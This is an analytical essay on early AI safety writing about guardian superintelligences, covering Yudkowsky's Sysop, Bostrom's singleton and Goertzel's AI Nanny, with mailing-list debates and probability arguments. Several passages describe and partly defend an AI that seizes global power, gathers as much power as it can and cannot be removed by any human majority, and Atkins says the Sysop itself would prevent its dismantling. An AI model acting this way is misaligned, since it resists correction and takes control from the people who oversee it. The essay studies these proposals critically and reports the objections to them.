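# Permanent and temporary guardian superintelligences in early AI safety writing

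## What a guardian superintelligence is, and what would make one permanent

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human, with the task of stopping anyone else from causing a global catastrophe and the power to do it. A sufficiently powerful human authority could fill the same role. Most of the early proposals date from about 2000 to 2014, when a few writers on advanced AI were trying to work out how humanity could survive the technologies they expected within decades.

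Early AI safety writers differed over how long a guardian superintelligence should last. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, predicted an AI that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and set no end date for its role. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a world order with a single decision-maker at the top and thought it might prove "perpetually stable". The AI developer Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wanted a more modest system that would hold back dangerous technology and give up control within 200 years.

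The proposals share some vocabulary. In a late-1990s essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition doesn't specify what the mind is made of. Yudkowsky thought the most likely route to one was self-improving AI, or "seed AI", a program that understands its own design well enough to write a better version of itself, which can then do the same. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point in history when technology first produces something smarter than a human.

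Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that wants good outcomes for people and keeps wanting them however much it rewrites itself. He thought safety had to depend entirely on what the AI wants, because nobody could safely count on restraining or fooling a mind far more intelligent than their own. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. No human supervisor could overrule a guardian built on that principle, so its rule could end only if its own goals led it to give up power.

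Mind uploading is the transfer of a human mind to a computer, for example by having tiny machines replace the brain's neurons one at a time with working copies. Yudkowsky expected everyone to be offered uploading. It also adds to a guardian's duties, because a person who can run minds on a computer can imprison them there.

### Who was writing, and where

Much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists, including the Extropians list, which was run in the 1990s by the Extropy Institute, an organisation of people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Its members included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, according to a Wikipedia passage that appears in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. In *LIST*, a message announcing a more practical offshoot, Yudkowsky (1999) named spectacular machines,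 policy for the remote future and "anarchocapitalistic ethics" among the parent list's favourite subjects. Anarcho-capitalists want markets to replace the state, so an all-powerful protector was not an obvious thing to propose on that list.

SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000. It was for people who already knew the basics, and Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one (*SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*). That July, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create a Friendly, self-improving AI (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). In January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said it had agreed to the change after Singularity University acquired its annual conference (MIRI, 2013).

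Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, according to a post to another mailing list, *everything-list and the Singularity*. Goertzel worked in commercial AI. In 2001 he was chief technology officer of a company called Webmind and wrote a line of praise for the front of Yudkowsky's book-length text. Ten years later he was running his own two firms, Novamente and Biomind. Bostrom, Goertzel and Yudkowsky read one another's work, so the fact that all three took the idea of a guardian seriously is weaker evidence for it than if three strangers had reached the same conclusion.

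### The case for having a guardian at all

The argument begins with the number of people who will be able to do great harm. Goertzel thought that advancing technology was clearly letting people cause more destruction with less money, education and intelligence. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training teaming up with terrorists, and to compare what they could do at the time with what they could do using the tools of a couple of decades later.

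Yudkowsky had already made a version of this argument about AI itself. More computing power lets researchers build an AI with less cleverness, because crude methods such as simulated evolution start to work. It helps much less with making the AI Friendly, which depends on design and understanding. If most countries banned the technology, he argued, it would still come within reach of more groups as hardware improved: first the states that ignored the ban, then factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement", and finally people who were not trying to build it.

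A single attacker among these people might be enough. Yudkowsky pictured a series of AIs reaching superhuman power one after another, most of them good, and compared the process to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. He gave no formula, but if each newcomer has the same small probability *p* of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance that *n* newcomers in a row are all peaceful is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent for a hundred newcomers and less than 1 per cent for five hundred. If *p* stays above some fixed level greater than zero and newcomers keep arriving, making people nicer on average only delays the first aggressor.

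A single aggressor is decisive only if it can beat its peaceful neighbours, or at least those without a strong defence. Yudkowsky noted that weapons outran shields during the twentieth century and that no shield of his day would survive a direct nuclear hit, but he thought that whether attack still beats defence at the limit of technology "could go either way". If defence wins, an aggressor does only local damage. Earlier powers might also limit the danger by screening later ones, so that *p* falls over time. But a group of powers that can reliably screen every newcomer is already close to being a guardian, so anyone who gives this reply concedes much of the case for one.

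Yudkowsky and Goertzel gave reasons why existing governments could not do a guardian's job. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies altogether, which he called relinquishment. When SL4 was five weeks old, a subscriber posted a *Washington Post* article about Joy's warning of "something like extinction" within two generations; the text survives in a reply by Greg A (2000). Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He thought a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger, and he suggested the worldwide abandonment of nuclear weapons as a test case. Goertzel expected that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see it as an opportunity.

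On regulation the two men had different complaints. Goertzel's was speed: agencies decide slowly, and technology accelerates. Yudkowsky's was competence. He expected legislators to adopt whichever safeguards sounded most absolute, and he doubted that any court could check whether a project's programmers had really made their AI Friendly or had only copied the visible features of one that was. (Speed is the easier complaint to answer, since a government can in principle build a faster agency.)

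Bostrom's version does not require a malicious actor. Independent powers can end up in an arms race that is costly even if it never leads to war. Agreements among equals may be unable to stop the race, but an authority above them all could.

I would put the weak point of the general case in its first step.

None of the three writers measured the trend this argument relies on. Goertzel thought recent social and technological trends strongly implied it, though he granted that it was not certain. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, and some eighty years after the first test only nine states have them, because the material is expensive to make and hard to hide. The argument therefore depends on technologies that are cheap, easy to conceal and mostly a matter of know-how. Engineered viruses may be like that, and AI might be too, if Yudkowsky was right about computing power. A guardian is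 also a risk. It replaces a long series of risks with a single one, and if the guardian turns out to be bad, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

The case for a guardian, even if accepted in full, does not establish when the guardian should leave. If more and more people can do more and more damage, the need for protection grows with time, and a guardian that departs after a century leaves behind a more dangerous world than the one it found, unless something else has changed. Anyone who wants a temporary guardian has to explain what that change would be.

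### Three questions about duration

Three questions separate the proposals from one another:

1. What ends the guardian's mandate? It could be a date, a condition in the world, the guardian's own judgement, a human decision, or nothing.
2. Who decides that the end has come?
3. What follows? Humans might govern themselves, another AI might take over, or there might be no authority at that level at all.

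A guardian is permanent if its mandate has no end, and temporary if the mandate ends on a set date, when a condition is met, or when humans decide to end it. If only the guardian's own judgement can end the mandate, the duration is open, and the guardian might leave after ten years or never. These categories describe the mandate, and the guardian's actual tenure may differ. A guardian with a 200-year term might refuse to leave, and one with an endless mandate might break down in its first decade.

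An end date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not people are ready. An end condition, such as "when humanity can protect itself", fits the purpose better but is much harder to check, because somebody has to judge whether it has been met. If the guardian is the judge, the condition adds little assurance beyond the guardian's own judgement. If people vote on it, they may be relying on information that the guardian controls, and they need the guardian to obey the result.

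A guardian's term can end without restoring human self-government. Goertzel's AI Nanny has an end date, but its mandate is to hand the world to a more intelligent AI. If a guardian has no successor, humans regain their freedom but, if the general case for a guardian was right, also face the original danger again. Other proposals specify less about how the guardian's rule would end. Bostrom's singleton need not end, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more, sets no duration in advance.

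### The system, the guardianship and the effects

The word "permanent" can apply to the system that serves as guardian, to the role of guardian, or to the effects of what the guardian did while it held power. These can end at different times.

Suppose that an AI called Harbour becomes guardian at the start of 2100 with a hundred-year mandate. In its first decade it closes every advanced chip factory outside three sites it controls, and it divides the land of Mars among the nations that exist at the time. On the last day of 2199 it passes its powers to a newer AI, Harbour II, and shuts itself down as promised. Although the first system is gone, people still live under a guardian, the division of Mars remains in place, and nobody outside the three sites remembers how to run an advanced chip factory.

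Harbour kept its word, and a child born in 2201 would notice no difference. If that child's generation later abolished the guardianship, some of the effects would fade. For example, engineers could relearn chip-making from old records in a few decades. The division of Mars would be harder to undo, because people would have built cities on the land and inherited the titles to it for a century. Lock-in usually means a state of institutions or values that nobody can reverse in practice, and a guardian can cause it well before its term ends.

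Even the end of the system is hard to define if the AI improves itself. Harbour might have rewritten all of its code several times before 2199, and its last version might resemble Harbour II more than it resembled the program that took power in 2100. If a time limit applied only to the system, an upgrade with a new name would satisfy it. People who want to be free of guardians after a hundred years would have to set the time limit on the guardianship itself, and decide separately which of the guardian's acts should lapse with it.

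## Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario

"Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do. Yudkowsky used the word for a superintelligent AI that would run all the matter in the Solar System in much the same way. He argued about the idea on the Extropians list in March 2001 and set it out more fully that June, in an interlude near the end of *Creating Friendly AI*. In the glossary he called the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

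Under Yudkowsky's proposal, programmers would, if all went well, build a "Transition Guide" rather than a Sysop. This would be the first Friendly AI far enough beyond humans to change the world in ways that no group of people could. It would decide what should happen to humanity, and how much of that it should decide at all. Yudkowsky predicted that it would gather as much power as it could (he thought that power corrupted only humans) and probably use that power to set up a Sysop. He classed the Sysop Scenario as a subgoal, meaning something an AI pursues only for its expected results, so a Friendly AI that expected bad results from a Sysop would not create one.

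### From the first AI to the offer

Yudkowsky's sequence starts from a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. He then expected four steps:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, by the fastest route available.
2. It constructs a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with tiny machines, as small as physics turns out to allow.
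4. Everyone alive gets a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying behind on Earth. People can also stay for a while to think about it.

Yudkowsky had a specific route in mind for the first step. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and an AI that understood the folding could design proteins to serve as machine parts. It could order the DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn the DNA into protein, so nanotechnology would take only as long as the laboratories needed to fill the order. That estimate now looks too short, because DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of a great many natural proteins by late 2020, and molecular factories did not follow. Yudkowsky also thought that a mind well beyond the human level would be enormously powerful even without such tools, so the rest of the scenario does not depend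 on this route.

The offer in the last step would be free. Yudkowsky told people who feared that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity that a Friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology would not care how much money anyone had. The shares would also be large, since a six-billionth of the Solar System, excluding the Sun, is about 4 × 10^17 kilograms, the mass of a rocky asteroid roughly 70 kilometres across.

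If the Sysop redivided the Solar System equally every time a new mind appeared, people who copied themselves quickly would soon reduce everyone to poverty. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the mass once, among the people alive at the time, and tracking ownership from then on. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would first have to provide a "Minimum Living Space", perhaps enough computing power to run the new mind at full speed until the end of the universe. He mentioned the scheme only to show that the problem was soluble. If the Sysop left after a thousand years, however, another authority would have to take over the ownership records and keep enforcing the rule about new minds.

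Those who stayed behind might keep the Earth. Yudkowsky thought this fair if the fraction of humanity that stayed was at least as large as Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. Earth makes up about three millionths of that mass, counting the Sun, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough. He called those who stayed "pedestrians" because they would be slow compared with everyone else but would still have rights.

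### Few rules, many hard cases

All the matter in the Solar System would become what Yudkowsky called "SysopMatter". People would still own their shares and do what they liked with them, but their instructions would pass through the Sysop, much as a program's requests pass through a computer's operating system. Nearly every request would succeed. If a person built a laser from his matter and aimed it at someone else's house, the laser would not fire and he would get an "illegal operation" error. Anyone who disliked feeling supervised could make the whole interface invisible until it blocked a request. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to argue that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

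The rules are based on consent. Nobody may kill another person, take more than their share of the Solar System, or upload someone against that person's will. The Sysop would grant any request within these limits, including a request to become a superintelligence. Yudkowsky counted every conscious being as a citizen, even one created inside a simulation. Its creator would have no right to keep it there or make it talk to him.

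Subscribers tested these rules with awkward examples. Justin Corwin wanted to simulate minds of about human level for a game theory study. Most of them would get hurt, and he would delete them all at the end. Yudkowsky told him to run the study in less detail, so that it created no conscious beings. In another message, Yudkowsky considered people who might want to live inside the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. They could take on Buffy's personality and push the real world to the back of their minds, but they would have to remember enough of it to keep consenting, because the real Buffy would never agree to stay in a world as horrible as hers.

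Yudkowsky also issued what he called a Standing Challenge: name one concrete thing that you should be able to do and that a Sysop would forbid. Robert Bradbury proposed manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would fall apart after 24 hours and who came with a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky replied that this was "probably child abuse, but I'm not sure", and allowed that there might be some version of the case that was acceptable. So the list of rules is short, but applying it means settling when a program becomes a person and when consent is genuine. Philosophers have not settled either question. Under a Sysop, everyone would live with whatever answers it reached. (Yudkowsky said that his own answers were guesses about what a Friendly AI would conclude, and that the programmers would not get to choose.)

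Yudkowsky thought different communities might still live by different rules, each running its own virtual operating system, a "Sysop skin", on top of the real one. A skin might ban money or alcohol for members who had agreed to the ban, but the underlying system would stop any member from creating and abusing another conscious being, even if the skin allowed it. He doubted that the future would look like this, mainly because such a patchwork of communities seemed too familiar.

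The Sysop would keep a presence on Earth too, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", to stop anybody from founding a society of torturers, absorbing the other residents or creating an AI on a home computer to torment it. People could not escape its reach by emigrating. When Corwin asked why he could not just fly away, Yudkowsky replied that the starship would be made of SysopMatter, as would anything its passengers built at the next star with tools from home. Unmodified human bodies could probably stay free of SysopMatter. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) considered this a cage, though a safe one, and preferred freedom with a risk of destruction.

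### The ace of spades and the torture society

Yudkowsky's case for a single Sysop starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as uploads in "polises". A polis is a computer perhaps a few metres across that holds trillions of minds or more. The polises are at peace, and Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explained why. Yudkowsky imagined such a world developing from the present one, with each new superintelligence founding a polis on its own definition of Friendliness. In his example, twelve of the first fourteen are good and two are "evil solipsists". The fifteenth is an aggressor, and it consumes everyone in the Solar System who isn't already behind another superintelligence's defences.

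If each of 100 independent superintelligences has, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With ten, it is under 10 per cent. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky similarly suggested that humanity might survive ten leading AI projects, but not a hundred, if computing power became so plentiful that a project could win by neglecting Friendliness.

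The figure of 63 per cent assumes independence, meaning that one superintelligence turning out badly does not change the odds for the rest. If all hundred run on copies of the same design, and the only danger is a flaw in that design, then either all of them are aggressors or none are, and the chance of at least one aggressor falls to 1 per cent. At the other extreme, if no two can both be aggressors, it is certain that exactly one of the hundred is. Yudkowsky's story, in which everybody picks their own definition of Friendliness, is fairly close to independence. A world in which most projects copied the first successful design would be a good deal safer on average, although a flaw in that design would leave no peaceful neighbours to help.

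If defence beats attack, the damage from an aggressor stays local. The risk of aggression would then no longer justify putting one AI in charge, though it would justify giving everyone defences.

But perfect defences would also protect torturers. Yudkowsky used the term "hell polis" for a society whose ruling class creates trillions of conscious beings and torments them. Because its defences are assumed to be perfect, nobody outside can break in to stop it. He thought this problem even worse than war. A Sysop would stop an aggressor from destroying others if attack were stronger than defence, and would protect the victims inside a closed society if defence were stronger.

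Yudkowsky did not discuss the cases between these two. Suppose an attacker needs ten times the resources of a defender. A single polis of ordinary size could not then defeat any of its neighbours, but eleven polises of that size could join forces and break into one that tortured its members. Independent societies might therefore keep the peace without a single guardian, provided they could agree to act and could find out what was happening inside other polises.

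Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience researcher and a regular on the list, argued about the second condition in December 2001. Sandberg had suggested a federation of communities under a universal constitution. Yudkowsky asked how the federation would detect a community that created and enslaved conscious beings entirely inside its own territory. Sandberg answered that such a system could start soon and adapt, and did not have to be perfect at the first attempt. Yudkowsky replied that some errors leave no chance of a second attempt, and that one community outside the federation could contain more suffering than all of history so far. His question about detection is hard to answer, because a federation that inspected every computer in every community would have much of the Sysop's surveillance power, though it could divide that power among several inspectors.

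Both arguments favour protection without an end date, for somewhat different reasons. To illustrate the card argument, suppose that one new superintelligence appears each year, with a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor. On average, the first aggressor arrives after 100 years. If a guardian blocks all newcomers for 200 years and then leaves, that average moves to year 300. Two centuries of peace are very valuable, but people in year 201 face the same odds as people did at the start, unless newcomers have become safer or defences have improved in the meantime.

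Protection would have to be unbroken as well as long, because someone could found a torture society during even a short gap. If its walls really are perfect, a torture society founded the day after the guardian leaves could last as long as its energy supply, and a second guardian arriving a year later could not stop it.

Yudkowsky did not claim that either danger was certain to last. He wrote that if someone showed that neither problem existed, or that a Sysop would not help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. He also wrote that a Friendly AI would prefer many independent civilisations if certain claims were true, such as that no single entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket. He considered these questions of fact for the AI to answer, and a Sysop that changed its mind could give up the role.

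### Sandberg and Atkins, 3 August 2001

The Sysop had critics from the beginning. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) gives a first-hand account of Yudkowsky presenting it around 2001 at a conference of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The five people who attended were amused and objected strongly that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. This account is one person's memory after more than twenty years, but the surviving messages from 2001 are similarly critical.

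The most substantial exchange began in a thread about stem cells that had drifted to whether a libertarian society was possible. A subscriber who signed himself "Reason" argued that it was not, because somebody would have to coerce the people who wanted to set up a different system. Brian Atkins, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, proposed the Sysop as a solution. He did not want to spend his life defending himself against everyone who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. He thought one "Blight" (a malevolent superintelligence in a Vernor Vinge novel) would be enough to kill everybody, and he expected the danger to grow as people became more capable. He asked what stable state there could be other than a Sysop or total death.

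Sandberg replied that "stable states are dead states". He preferred a society in a "self-organised critical state", a term from physics. The usual example is a sandpile that receives one grain at a time. Most grains have little effect, some set off small avalanches, and a few set off large ones. Sandberg thought disasters would happen, countermeasures would emerge, and society would keep growing. But an avalanche in such a pile can be as large as the pile itself. If the grains are people, an avalanche of that size leaves nobody to develop a countermeasure. Sandberg's alternative therefore works only if humanity spreads so widely that no disaster can reach all of it.

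Atkins replied that by "stable" he had meant only a bottom layer of services that would keep society from sliding towards extinction. He compared it to the U.S. Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. This deals with the objection that a Sysop would freeze society, since people can change nearly everything about how they live while coercion stays banned.

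The comparison is misleading about who holds power. Americans can amend their constitution if two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose a change and three-quarters of the states ratify it. Reason had asked what would prevent a group from using its freedom to dismantle the Sysop. Nine minutes after sending the comparison to Sandberg, Atkins told Reason that the Sysop itself would prevent it. People could get rid of the Sysop only by convincing it that this was the most Friendly thing to do, so no majority, however large, could overrule it.

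Sandberg's next objection came from mathematical logic. He expected "undecidable threats" to exist, which no finite amount of computing could classify as dangerous or safe. In a related result, Alan Turing had proved that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A Sysop faced with such threats would have to either keep humanity within a small range of well-understood activities or let some unknown dangers through.

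Atkins asked for an example. He thought the Sysop could find out what anything did by simulating it, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. He was right in principle about finite machines, because a machine with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, but simulating one until then can take too long to be practical. A program with only 300 bits of memory can pass through as many as 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

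However, a guardian can watch a machine and interrupt it, without predicting everything the machine will ever do. With the "illegal operation" error, the Sysop lets you build the laser but stops you when you aim it at a house. Sandberg's objection still applies to dangers that act too fast to interrupt, and to those that nobody recognises as harmful until it is too late. A new physics experiment might pose both kinds of danger. In such cases the Sysop would still have to choose between forbidding some harmless things and permitting some deadly ones.

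Sandberg and Atkins then disagreed about the resources the Sysop would need to watch everyone. Sandberg argued that it would need to process about as much information as the whole of society, and would have to become more complex whenever any part of society did. Either growth would stop, or society would end up inside a system that used most of its resources to monitor itself. Atkins thought the Sysop only had to be as intelligent as the most intelligent individual it protected. It could store what it learned about each new thing and send copies of itself wherever they were needed, so it would be a steady overhead, like electricity or government.

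Atkins was probably right that the Sysop need not take up an ever larger share of society's computing power. If it used 5 per cent of every computer to check what the rest was doing, for example, its share would stay at 5 per cent however large society became. But he was wrong about how intelligent it would have to be, because people can conspire. Jim Fehlinger had pointed out in March that a Sysop would need to out-think any group of its clients. Atkins himself warned Reason that, without a Sysop, groups might gang up on an individual, and they could also gang up on a Sysop. Sandberg was therefore right that the guardian must keep growing with the society it protects. A guardian with no end date would have to rewrite itself repeatedly for as long as the society grows, without ever losing its original purpose.

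Sandberg also compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot. He argued that such rulers fail because they would need accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can have. Atkins told Reason that the Sysop had nothing to do with central planning, because people would make their own plans and it would intervene only against those who interfered with others. A Sysop with this role would need to know much less than a planner, so Sandberg's objection is much weaker against it. But it would still need to know what people want in order to judge whether they consented, and even Yudkowsky could not say whether there was consent in the case of Bradbury's 24-hour girlfriend.

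Sandberg objected partly to how Atkins had framed the choice. The case for a Sysop assumed that certain technologies were instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that the only safe course was to keep them in as few hands as possible. He thought both assumptions debatable. He also disliked the suggestion that the only alternative was global death, which seemed to settle the question before anyone had analysed it. None of this was new to Sandberg, who recalled an article in the magazine *Extropy* about "nanarchy", which the science-fiction website Orion's Arm defines as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots without human control.

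Atkins denied holding that view. He said that a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people would be bad enough for him, and that the Sysop would restrict what people did to one another with a technology but not who could have it. He was eager to hear a better solution but had not yet heard one, and he thought Sandberg bore as much of the burden of proof as he did. He was right about the burden of proof, since Sandberg conceded that his own alternative was messy and hard to analyse. Sandberg had also worried that opponents would portray transhumanists as people who wanted a computer to rule the world. Atkins told him that the institute had removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website months before and now used the term "Transition Guide". *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had released seven weeks earlier, still had a whole subsection on the Sysop.

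Sandberg's strongest objection was that the Sysop, while looking for threats, might run into one that destroyed it, and that humanity might die too because the Sysop had not allowed people the dispersal and freedom that could have saved some of them. Atkins replied that the Sysop would warn everyone it could, but a warning would not help much, because people's tools, ships and computers would all run through the failing system.

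Fehlinger had a related worry, that the Sysop itself might eventually change in some way nobody had foreseen. "Forever is such a long time", he wrote. If a guardian has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of going irreparably wrong, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 10,000 years, the same as for the hundred superintelligences. Yudkowsky answered that a Sysop under enough pressure would give up the role, but this assumes that its judgement is still sound, which Fehlinger doubted.

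A better reply is that the yearly risk might fall. If it starts at 0.01 per cent and halves every century, the total risk over all future time is only about 2 per cent. The same reply would work for independent societies if new superintelligences became safer over time. Yudkowsky had some reason to expect faster improvement from a Sysop, because he thought a Friendly AI would find and correct its own mistakes, whereas each new superintelligence would add another chance of failure. In 2001 he based that expectation on a design argument, which he could not test without a working AI.

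## Bostrom's singleton and why it might never end

Yudkowsky's Sysop would be one kind of singleton, a term Bostrom introduced in informal remarks in 2002 and wrote up in 2005. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

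Bostrom's definition sets no minimum duration. A world republic that could put down any rebellion would be a singleton even if its citizens voted a year later to split it into independent countries. But an agency that can defeat every threat to its supremacy can stay in power as long as it likes, so whether it ends depends largely on what it, or the people who control it, want.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. He also thought a singleton could exist without a ruler. For example, people might adopt a moral code that tells them to favour others who follow it, perhaps by trading only with them. If one person in ten follows the code, followers give up most of their possible trading partners, but once nine in ten follow it, holdouts lose most of theirs and have a selfish reason to join. Bostrom would call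 the result a singleton if people can check who complies and the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society.

A singleton need not protect anyone. *Singleton*, an entry in LessWrong's community-written glossary, includes the case of one that wipes out civilisation as soon as it takes power. Bostrom said that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. His "singleton hypothesis" holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this "more likely true than not", but he was not proposing to build one.

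Bostrom's main evidence was the long growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. He added that a catastrophe could speed up the process, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. The trend is less steady than this suggests, because the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 mostly through the breakup of empires. Bostrom also noted that cryptography works against some singletons by making central control harder.

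### Four benefits, and how long each needs

Bostrom listed four problems that a good singleton could solve but independent powers might not. He did not ask how long the singleton would have to stay in place for each problem, though the time needed differs.

The first problem is arms races. A singleton could dismantle every arsenal within a decade, but engineers would still know how to build the weapons. If it then dissolved into rival states, each would have to worry that another was rearming. Temporary control is enough only if something else has changed by the time it ends, for example if someone has invented defences that make the weapons useless.

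The second is a race to colonise space. In Hanson's 1998 model, settlers without a common authority burn up the resources of the universe in their hurry to claim more of it. This race ends when there is nothing left to claim. A singleton could assign an owner to every reachable star and then leave, if the owners could defend their property. But it would have to stay for a long time first, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need a million years to cross it.

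The third is extreme inequality, which could arise if one state or person developed superintelligence first and used it to take most of the world's resources. A singleton that already existed could share out the gains more fairly. A short period of control might do a lot of good, because the main danger comes at the moment of the breakthrough. But over longer periods inequality can return by itself. If two groups start out equally rich and one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, the first is about seven times as rich after 200 years and about 17,000 times as rich after 1,000.

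The fourth problem, evolution, gives the strongest reason for permanent control. Bostrom made the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay he told the SL4 list had been half-written since 2001. He imagined uploads who hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software because it does the work better, until nobody conscious is left. He also imagined a society where people who spend time on art, jokes and friendship lose out to competitors who only work. In both cases, intelligence and technology keep advancing while everything people value disappears.

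No individual can stop this by refusing to take part, because those who refuse leave fewer descendants. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy that changes which kinds of mind do best. A singleton could, for example, tax minds that do nothing but work and copy themselves, and spend the money on other minds.

The competition would start again when the tax ended. Suppose one mind in a billion is a pure worker, and pure workers multiply 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else. They would become half the population after about 2,100 years. A singleton that holds their share constant for 200 years and then leaves postpones that date by 200 years. It could leave safely only if pure workers no longer existed and nobody could create new ones, or if some other arrangement kept the tax in place.

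### The loss of outside correction

All four benefits assume a good singleton. States can turn bad too, but Bostrom pointed out that when a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation does. He was also concerned that there would be no other societies outside the singleton to help repair the damage. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, others may overtake or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, ideas and technologies reach it from abroad, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere.

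Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within its borders. People could then move between regions and copy what worked, which would help correct the regions' mistakes. This would do much less to correct the singleton's own mistakes, since every region would be under its authority and none would be strong enough to remove it.

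Bostrom turned to duration only at the end of the paper, where he suggested in two sentences that a singleton might last for ever if tools such as surveillance and mind control let it stop internal challengers before they became dangerous. His "more likely true than not" applies to whether a singleton forms, not to whether it lasts.

The mechanism deals with rebels and conspirators, but a singleton might also end because it changes its mind, decays through accumulated errors or decides to dissolve itself. The mechanism also fits some kinds of singleton much better than others. A dictatorship might well use mind control to stay in power, but a world republic that used it on its voters would no longer be a republic in any useful sense.

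### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In November 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about singletons on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, as part of a discussion of whether one project could get so far ahead in AI or brain emulation (uploading) that it could take over the world. Another participant, Carl Shulman, argued that if owners could keep emulated workers obedient, a state could also use such emulations to create a global singleton.

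Hanson (2008) replied that people can frame any big technology as a total war, in which each side expects the other to accept only complete victory. This expectation is self-fulfilling, because once a substantial group believes in such a war, the others have to fight it. He hoped that firms working on emulation would instead pursue profits and come to depend on one another.

Yudkowsky thought this was true only of some technologies. If progress is smooth, nobody can dominate, even when nobody shares their discoveries. If progress is steeper, a project that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull ahead, and sharing prevents that. If there are "upward cliffs", a single discovery can let its finder take over, however much everyone had shared before. Expectations decide the outcome only in the second case. He placed nanotechnology in that case and AI in the third.

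In *Singletons Rule OK*, posted the next day, he explained why he would want a singleton anyway. Without one, he expected powerful minds to waste vast resources on deterrence and on Hanson's race through space, and sadists to own captive minds that nobody could rescue. These were largely his old reasons for a Sysop, but he now drew a weaker conclusion, that a satisfactory future needed either a singleton or "certain stable global properties" that ruled out these outcomes.

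Yudkowsky also had a fallback in case no AI could improve fast enough to take over. Uploads could set up an operating system for the world, with a constitution and a "root account" that had authority over everything else. A majority vote would control this account, so voters could change the system, whereas nobody could change a Sysop without persuading it. But a majority could also vote to permit slavery, so the system could not guarantee Yudkowsky's goal that the worst horrors never happen again.

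Hanson was less hostile to singletons than Yudkowsky had supposed. He agreed that people would not obviously reject one if they could choose its type, but he objected to the fight over creating it. He thought a project that announced its AI would take over the world was declaring war on everybody else. If AIs turned out to be unable to take over easily, he argued, the announcement could start a serious conflict for nothing. Yudkowsky replied that his project had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket.

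Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted its assumptions. The one he found hardest to believe was that an AI could double its abilities in something like an hour, far faster than any earlier kind of growth. So they disagreed mainly about the speed of AI progress, and much less about whether a good singleton would be welcome. Neither raised the possibility of a time limit in these posts, though it bears on Hanson's worry, because rivals have less reason to fight a takeover if they believe a promise that it will end.

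### From a decisive lead to a lasting order

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tied the singleton more closely to AI. The first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and could then form a singleton. Human leaders do not always use such a lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not impose a world government. Bostrom thought an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it would not have to keep a divided government or a reluctant army on its side.

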